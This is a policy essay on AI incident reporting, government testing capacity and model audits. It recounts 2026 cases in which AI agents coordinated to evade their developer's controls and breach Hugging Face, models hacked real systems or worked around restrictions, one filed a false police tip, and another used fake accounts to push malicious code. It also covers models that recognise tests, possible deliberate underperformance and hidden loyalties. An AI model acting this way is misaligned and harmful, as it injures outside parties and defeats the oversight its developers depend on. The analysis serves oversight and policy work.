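Detection worked reasonably well, at least before the breach. Staff saw the agents' behaviour in May, June and July, and their main mistake was classifying it as a series of security faults. OpenAI knew how to handle a flaw in someone else's software because the security industry has long had a routine for reporting those, but it had no comparable routine for discovering that its own agents were working together to get round its controls. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of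 the agents' messages at the time, and some early signals could, with hindsight, have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face, the victim, made the breach public on July 16. It announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model was behind the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's seven bullet points a week later. The public learned about the warning signs only when OpenAI's full report came out in August.

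SB 53 probably required none of this. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. The agents were in a test designed to bring out hacking. One could argue that this was not a test of deception, and that secretly getting round a company's controls is deceptive, but IFP concluded that the law did not require disclosure. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, and the breach looks like the kind of cyberattack it covers. However, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is unclear whether the duty to report applied.

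The FRONTIER Act would have done better, but how much better depends on when OpenAI first had reason to believe it had lost control of a model. If that was by July 5, its report would have been due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it was only on July 19, the report would have been due on July 22, a day after the company disclosed the incident anyway. An early report would also have helped only if an official had understood it and questioned the decision to resume testing within those three days. The bill requires the Commerce Department to review every developer's report but sets no deadline for the review.

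More worryingly, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A model that used such access to interfere with the monitoring could remove the evidence that every later step depends on.

### The incidents Anthropic found in its records

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found all four cases in its own records. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

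Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Because the cases involved no deception, injury or enormous damage, they appear to fall outside all four of SB 53's categories. The law is meant to reveal emerging risks, yet it apparently did not cover misaligned models breaking into strangers' computers, and the public found out because Anthropic chose to publish. It is less clear whether EU rules cover the cases, since the Code might treat some of the break-ins as serious security breaches.

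On October 9 Anthropic reported a wider set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

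One of these cases shows that an incident can go unnoticed even when it has a victim. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police received the tip immediately, but the site marked it as spam, and nobody had reason to suspect that it came from an AI model in a test. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

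No AI law seems to have required Anthropic to report the tip. It injured nobody, and a false tip that goes straight to spam is hardly serious harm as the EU defines it. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the model may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents with models below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act requires reports only for frontier models. An agent that gets round a restriction to mislead the police is still worth knowing about, particularly if the company's larger models behave the same way.

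### Learning from near misses

Aviation is the usual model for a better system. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

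The US government responded with a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, removes names and identifying details from the reports and publishes many of them for other crews to read. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence from the companies involved.

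An AI version would need triggers that engineers can check. People could argue at length about whether a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is much easier to establish whether an agent reached a network it was barred from, used a password nobody had given it, or accessed an outside company's systems without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report by late May, and all four of Anthropic's break-ins would have qualified whether or not the models had concealed anything.

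These triggers should cover near misses, including failed attempts, and should apply to internal models as well as released ones. OpenAI's failed attempt on May 8 did no damage, but it was the first known sign of the behaviour that led to the breach. A near-miss rule would also help against misuse. SB 53 does not require a company to tell anyone when it blocks a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, even though the person it blocked may try another company's model. For people who worry about an AI race, requiring every company to report also helps because the most candid company no longer looks like the most dangerous one.

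Companies also need a duty to monitor their models for warning signs. The reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both start when the developer learns of a problem, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report and less risk of a fine. A lack of reports from that company is also much weaker evidence that its models are safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring would catch the tendency 90% of the time, a year without reports lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would catch the tendency only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 18%. An agency that receives no reports therefore needs to know how good the company's monitoring is, which requires setting minimum standards and checking that companies meet them.

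Every current proposal is weak on investigation. A report under SB 53 has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act requires similarly little, though officials could require more by regulation, and it does not appear to let them subpoena a developer's records after an incident. OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour.

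The final step, sharing the lesson, gets even less attention. California's emergency office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, but the report must be anonymised and aggregated, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. If it gave only a total, such as seven loss-of-control incidents, another developer's engineers would not learn that agents had used a software store as a message board. NASA's reports are anonymous too, but they describe what happened in enough detail for a pilot to recognise the same danger.

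Whistleblower protection matters most when a company has misclassified an event. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who maintains the software store and notices strange messages in it may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public file a confidential report but does not protect them from being fired for it.

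Aviation's practice of offering immunity for reporting mistakes would need changes to suit AI. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually in the plane and has a strong interest in preventing another. But an AI company may profit from the haste that caused its incident, and a promise of immunity could become an easy way to excuse that haste. It would be safer to protect individual employees fully, and to give companies leniency only when they promptly report incidents they did not cause recklessly.

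### California reconsiders its definition

Governor Newsom has accepted that the definition of an incident is too narrow. On September 18, 2026, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the AI safety laws by November 16. These changes were to include an updated definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported. The order also asked about independent verifiers inside the companies and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

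The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says they would expand incident reporting, require companies to develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Combining these measures makes sense because warnings are of little use to an office that has no power to act on them.

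None of this has changed the law yet. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The new legislature meets on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". Until a bill passes, a company whose model repeated the Hugging Face attack would have the same limited duties in California as OpenAI had in July.

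In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, so the state will have to decide which reports to read first.

### Floods of reports, and silence

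OpenAI's report describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a common problem in training and evaluations. If broad triggers made every instance reportable, a small state office could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the one that mattered. Companies might prefer to report everything, since nobody could later accuse them of hiding anything.

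Companies should sort incidents by severity before reporting them. A company could report within three days when an agent breaks into an outside system or takes control of an internal one, and send a quarterly summary of minor evasions with a few full examples. The agency could then look for changes in the pattern without reading every case. It would still need technical staff to decide which events require a three-day report and to revise that rule when it turns out to be wrong.

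A second objection is that the number of reports does not measure the risk. Imagine one company has 40 incidents a year and detects 10% of them, while another has 10 and detects 80%. The first reports four and the second eight, so the safer company looks twice as dangerous. Newspapers and politicians will probably make this comparison anyway. An agency can reduce the damage by publishing the number of reported incidents alongside how well each company monitors its models, and by treating a rise in reports after monitoring improves as good news.

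The hardest problem is a model that hides its behaviour well enough to produce no incident. Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting but call it necessary but insufficient, because the most severe cases may be impossible to detect, trace to a model or recover from. Reporting could make this problem worse. A company under pressure to report fewer escapes will train its models against the escapes it catches. That may produce a model that no longer tries to escape, or one that tries only in ways the monitors miss, and the number of reports would fall either way.

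Even so, the models of 2026 have left plenty of evidence. OpenAI's agents wrote many of their messages in plain text, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four break-ins. Reports of incidents in real systems can also help fill a serious gap in the research while models are still easy to catch. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of tendencies such as deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025, and found that none gave strong evidence on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Companies could guard against the perverse effect by keeping some of their monitoring out of training, which would let them check whether a fall in incidents is genuine.

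California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is due by January 1, 2027. The governor's office has already counted dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The report could leave out all of these cases and still be correct under the current definition of a critical safety incident.

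## Does government technical capacity help whichever threat dominates?

Even a prompt incident report is of little use unless someone in government can understand it and act in time. Doing so requires technical capacity, which has five parts: staff who understand frontier models, secure computers and facilities, access to the models and to company records, legal authority, and a way to reach the people who make decisions. A government can have some of these without the others.

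*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the work into three functions. Situational awareness means noticing and understanding new capabilities and risks, policy agility means changing the rules quickly in response, and incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong. CNAS wants CAISI to lead on situational awareness. For the other two, it recommends an interagency working group, contingency plans, exercises with AI companies and a review after each incident. Much of this would fall to other agencies, so a bigger CAISI budget would not pay for it.

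### CAISI's resources and mandate

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP's figure is about $15 million because it includes a loan from a federal technology fund.

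CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, in April, then reversed the decision while Burns was still joining. The department instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left in July after three months, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still had both jobs in November.

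According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems, looks for back doors in them, and opposes burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The description does not mention loss of control or the use of AI to gather power. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: two concerned the spread of American AI, one concerned competition with China, and two concerned security.

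Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can decline to share a model. CAISI also has few people to examine the models it receives. Neither the team that works with companies on pre-release tests nor the cyber team is hiring, according to NIST's careers page.

### What more money would buy

IFP estimates that $84 million a year would cover all the work assigned to CAISI in the administration's AI Action Plan. The largest item, at $24.6 million, is developing tests and standards. Monitoring the field and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, and sharing findings and working with industry and other countries would cost another $10.2 million.

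To calculate the total, IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, multiplies it by 1.8 to get the full cost of an employee, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 18% for outside contracts and computing. This comes to about $456,000 a person, so $84 million would pay for about 184 staff. At the same rates, CAISI's $10 million pays for about 22. IFP also describes a "limited" CAISI for $26 million, which could run basic tests but would not have the staff to build AI incident response into industry standards.

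Computing accounts for less than $6 million of the $84 million, so IFP is mainly proposing to hire people. The Federation of American Scientists puts more weight on facilities. Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would also give emergency assessments directly to the President and the National Security Council.

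Congress has supported CAISI but moved slowly. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would pay for about 44 people at IFP's rates. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the bill's cap on technical experts, but withdrew both. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also have a draft bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and preempt many state AI laws, so anyone who supports the legal basis would have to decide whether to accept preemption.

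The administration also wants more money for CAISI. It requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, up from $11 million, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by 14%, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). But an authorization only permits Congress to spend money later. On November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, the spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft.

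### Expertise in Britain, powers in Brussels

Britain has invested much more heavily for its size. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK AI Security Institute as a share of total government spending. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and tests frontier models before their release. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it too depends on companies' goodwill.

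The EU's AI Office has powers that the British institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model for testing, order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many promoted AI research and adoption or dealt with other parts of the Act.

The US government also has strong powers, including export controls. The officials who hold them are not the ones who test models, and this caused problems in 2026.

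### The response to Claude Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large-scale cyberattacks with little human help. Companies with early access warned officials that it could make critical infrastructure less secure. IFP argues that the government had more than a year's warning of such abilities and was still largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power, water and other vital infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

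*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how policy then changed repeatedly. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested that companies should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do. On June 2 Trump instead signed an order for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government before releasing them. Less than two weeks later the Commerce Department put Anthropic's models under export controls, which in practice shut off public access. It lifted the controls at the end of June.

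The government was reacting to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models. A well-staffed agency might have checked that claim quickly and either cleared the models or given the government a better reason to restrict them.

At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI did extra safety tests, and then released it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this a bar on release, but a White House official quoted by Lau and colleagues insisted that "no such permission is required or granted".

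CAISI existed in both cases, so the contrast does not show that testing is the way to avoid a clumsy ban. Fall joined talks with Anthropic about restoring access only after the Commerce Department imposed the controls. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the government mattered at least as much as safety standards. A larger CAISI would probably have helped in April, when agencies struggled to understand what Mythos could do, but it might have made little difference in June, because officials could restrict the models without its advice.

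That month, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the reported pause and pointed out that the order gave instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA.

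### Different threats, different agencies

An agency that deals well with one threat may have the wrong staff or powers for another.

| Threat | Skills | What staff must see | Powers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological capability | Biology, weapons expertise | Models and safeguards before release | Delay a release; start defensive measures |
| Misaligned internal model | Machine learning, computer security | Internal models, logs and test results | Inspect a company; stop a test or internal use |
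| Rival state's progress | Intelligence analysis, chips | Foreign models; classified information | None for public models; export controls to act |
| Company or official gathering power | Auditing, law, computer forensics | Who uses the best models, and for what | Investigate without permission from the suspect |

CAISI's mandate fits the biological threat best. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for this threat with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have relevant specialists. Acting on a bad result is harder. Software companies may have needed only a few weeks to find and patch holes using a private version of Mythos. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, and AI testers can't produce them. A government serious about this threat therefore has to spend much of the money on public health.

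Testing before release would not have covered the internal OpenAI prototype behind most of the damage in July. An agency dealing with a misaligned model like that needs to see the company's logs while the company is still using the model. CAISI has some of the right skills, and its staff have published research on models that cheat in tests of AI agents. But the smallest item in IFP's budget, $3.5 million or about 4% of the total, has to pay for recruiting experts as well as for work with researchers on methods of controlling models and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

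CAISI can study some of a rival state's models without anyone's cooperation. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June with downloadable weights. Studying secret models and military uses requires intelligence sources and staff who can judge them. People who fear that China will take the lead would find all of this useful. Those who fear the race itself would rather have an agency that could verify limits on both sides, which is not in CAISI's mandate. Regular reports that a rival is catching up could make American companies hurry more.

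Of the threats, power concentration requires the most different kind of agency. Someone looking for a secret loyalty in a company's model needs the right to inspect how the company trained it, even if the company objects. If the suspect is a senior official, the agency also needs independence from the government. In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried their account, along with the view that this could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Quick access to the president would be valuable during a biological emergency but dangerous if the president were the one abusing AI. People who fear this would want the agency to report to Congress as well and to have a director whom the president could not easily remove.

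CAISI's present plans would thus mainly help against misuse and a rival state. More money would still let the government hire staff who could learn to investigate internal models, so it is a reasonable investment for people worried about misalignment. It would do much less against power concentration unless Congress changed who controls the agency.

### Why start before a crisis

Government budgets change much more slowly than AI does. In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. An agency that discovered a new need in June would normally have waited about fifteen months for the money, and would then have had to hire people. IFP suggests quicker sources, such as moving money within NIST, but doubts that small stopgaps like borrowing staff from other agencies would be enough to fund even a limited CAISI.

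Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government without expertise faces a choice between cracking down and accepting whatever happens. They worry especially about open models, because attackers can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. Officials who can't tell a dangerous open model from a harmless one may ban both, so people who dislike regulation also have a reason to support government testing. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a critic of AI "doomers", accepted that the cyber risks from Mythos were more real than most.

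The most obvious objection is that the industry could capture the agency. NIST describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and the center depends on companies for access to their models. OpenAI has called for it to get more money and support. IFP favors a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support partnerships and fellowships. A company that helps fund its tester and can refuse to hand over its next model has a good deal of influence over the results. Public funding and a legal right of access would reduce this problem more directly than refusing to hire from AI companies, which would exclude much of the available expertise.

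Another concern is that security agencies will take over. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think this is more likely if civilian agencies are weak, because security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and would be the easy fallback. That is a good argument for strengthening CAISI, but it assumes that a civilian agency stays transparent, and CAISI stopped publishing even though it is civilian. Congress would have to protect publication separately, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

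Even a well-funded and independent agency may be unable to act on what it finds. CNAS recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Drafting one now, while companies are still cooperating, would be sensible. Until such powers exist, CAISI can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing its findings. The US road safety agency publishes its crash tests so that buyers can compare cars, but it can also set safety standards, a power CAISI lacks over AI models.

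## Do model evaluations and outside audits serve every threat equally?

A government that hires good technical staff still needs ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it follows its instructions. An audit checks whether a company's staff follow the safety rules and whether its controls work. People often call all three "evaluation", which can make funding for evaluation sound equally useful against every threat.

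### What a model can do

To test hacking ability, evaluators often build a simulated network and hide a protected piece of data, called the flag, inside it. They switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, tell it to retrieve the flag, and repeat the test to see how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 on the task 43 times.

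AISI also tests models' scientific skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. By December 2025, the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

Evaluators can also measure how well a model's safeguards hold. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way to get round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

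Officials can learn a good deal about misuse from these results together. An official who knows what a model can do and how long its safeguards would delay a skilled attacker can make a reasonable guess at how much the model would help that attacker. The official still needs other sources to find out whether the attacker could get the necessary materials.

Capability tests are less useful against misalignment. A model that can't break out of a test environment is fairly safe inside it whatever its aims are, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

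### What a model tends to do

AISI's hacking test also produced unplanned evidence about propensity. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

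Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tried to find out why. They built simulated copies of the original test, ran Mythos 5 and other companies' models in them, and studied the models' actions and reasoning. They also asked the models about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The other models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

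Evaluators therefore can't rely on what a model says it would do. They have to watch it act, and even that is useful only if the model acts the same way outside the test. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. During one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news story about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reported this figure.

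Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, an evaluator who ran 100 tests would see it misbehave about ten times. If it suspected a test in 96 of the 100 runs, only the other four could reveal any misbehaviour, and the evaluator would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

The real effect could be much smaller, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Nobody seems to know how large the effect is. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.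 Newer models behaved better in tests resembling the Mythos 5 incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

Propensity tests can give a strong warning of misalignment, but they can't yet show that a model is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested.

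### What the company does

An audit can show things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a shift from companies reporting on themselves towards independent verification.

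*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits the law requires. Every year from January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, then writes a report that explains each failure and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

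No company has had an Illinois audit yet. The closest thing to a result is METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, which raised doubts about the company's monitoring.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also require incident reports, goes further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

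The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do and how well aligned they are;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
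- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

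| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers (bill) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Whether safeguards make the risk acceptable | Whether internal controls work |
| What the auditor may see | Unredacted versions of what the company publishes | Unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time | Whatever the company agrees to show |
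| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| After a bad finding | Redacted report published; attorney general can seek fines | If catastrophe is imminent, referral within 72 hours and a possible order to stop | Company and board are expected to fix it |

These audits differ most in the standard they apply. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a vague one could pass easily. A FRONTIER Act verifier would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, which is more useful to know but much harder to judge. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding.

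Under the accord, outside evaluators' access and freedom to publish depend on their contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

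Compulsory audits appeal to people worried about a race between companies mainly because no company can save time by skipping them. Companies can skip voluntary checks. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time in September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. People who fear a Chinese lead will notice that all six companies in the accord are American.

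### Secret loyalties and private access

Someone who fears a coup needs to know whether anyone has trained a model to secretly serve their own interests, and who can use the strongest models, and for what purposes. None of these three regimes includes a standard evaluation for either. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack systems in unintended ways. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, much as California's SB 53 does. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful federal activity, as SB 53 does.

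Anthropic devotes less than one page of its 186-page August risk report to arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty, is low.

Research suggests that auditors with enough access could find some hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The objective was harmless, however, and a conspirator who knew the auditors' methods would presumably hide a model's secret loyalty more carefully.

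Checking who uses a model is a more ordinary problem. An auditor could sample records of internal use, compare them with what managers had approved, and look for people whose activity nobody monitors. Hospitals already check which staff have opened which patients' records. But the most dangerous user might be the chief executive, so auditors would need a right of access that no executive could withdraw, and somewhere outside the company to report what they found.

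### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Accountants learned this when Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In 2002 the US Congress set up a board to inspect auditors of public companies, banned those auditors from selling their clients many other services, and made each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor. It also required audit firms to change the partner in charge of an audit every five years.

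Some of this already has a parallel in AI. The accord's board committee resembles the independent directors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report each year on their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But it is also using Accenture, a large consulting firm, and such firms may struggle to avoid other business with AI companies.

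The accord has no comparable check on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, even though Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter accreditation.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A central fund and rechecks would not be difficult to set up for AI, but random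 assignment would be, because AI has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had.

AI companies are also discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers fund that body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. An AI version would need a similar supervisor to be credible.

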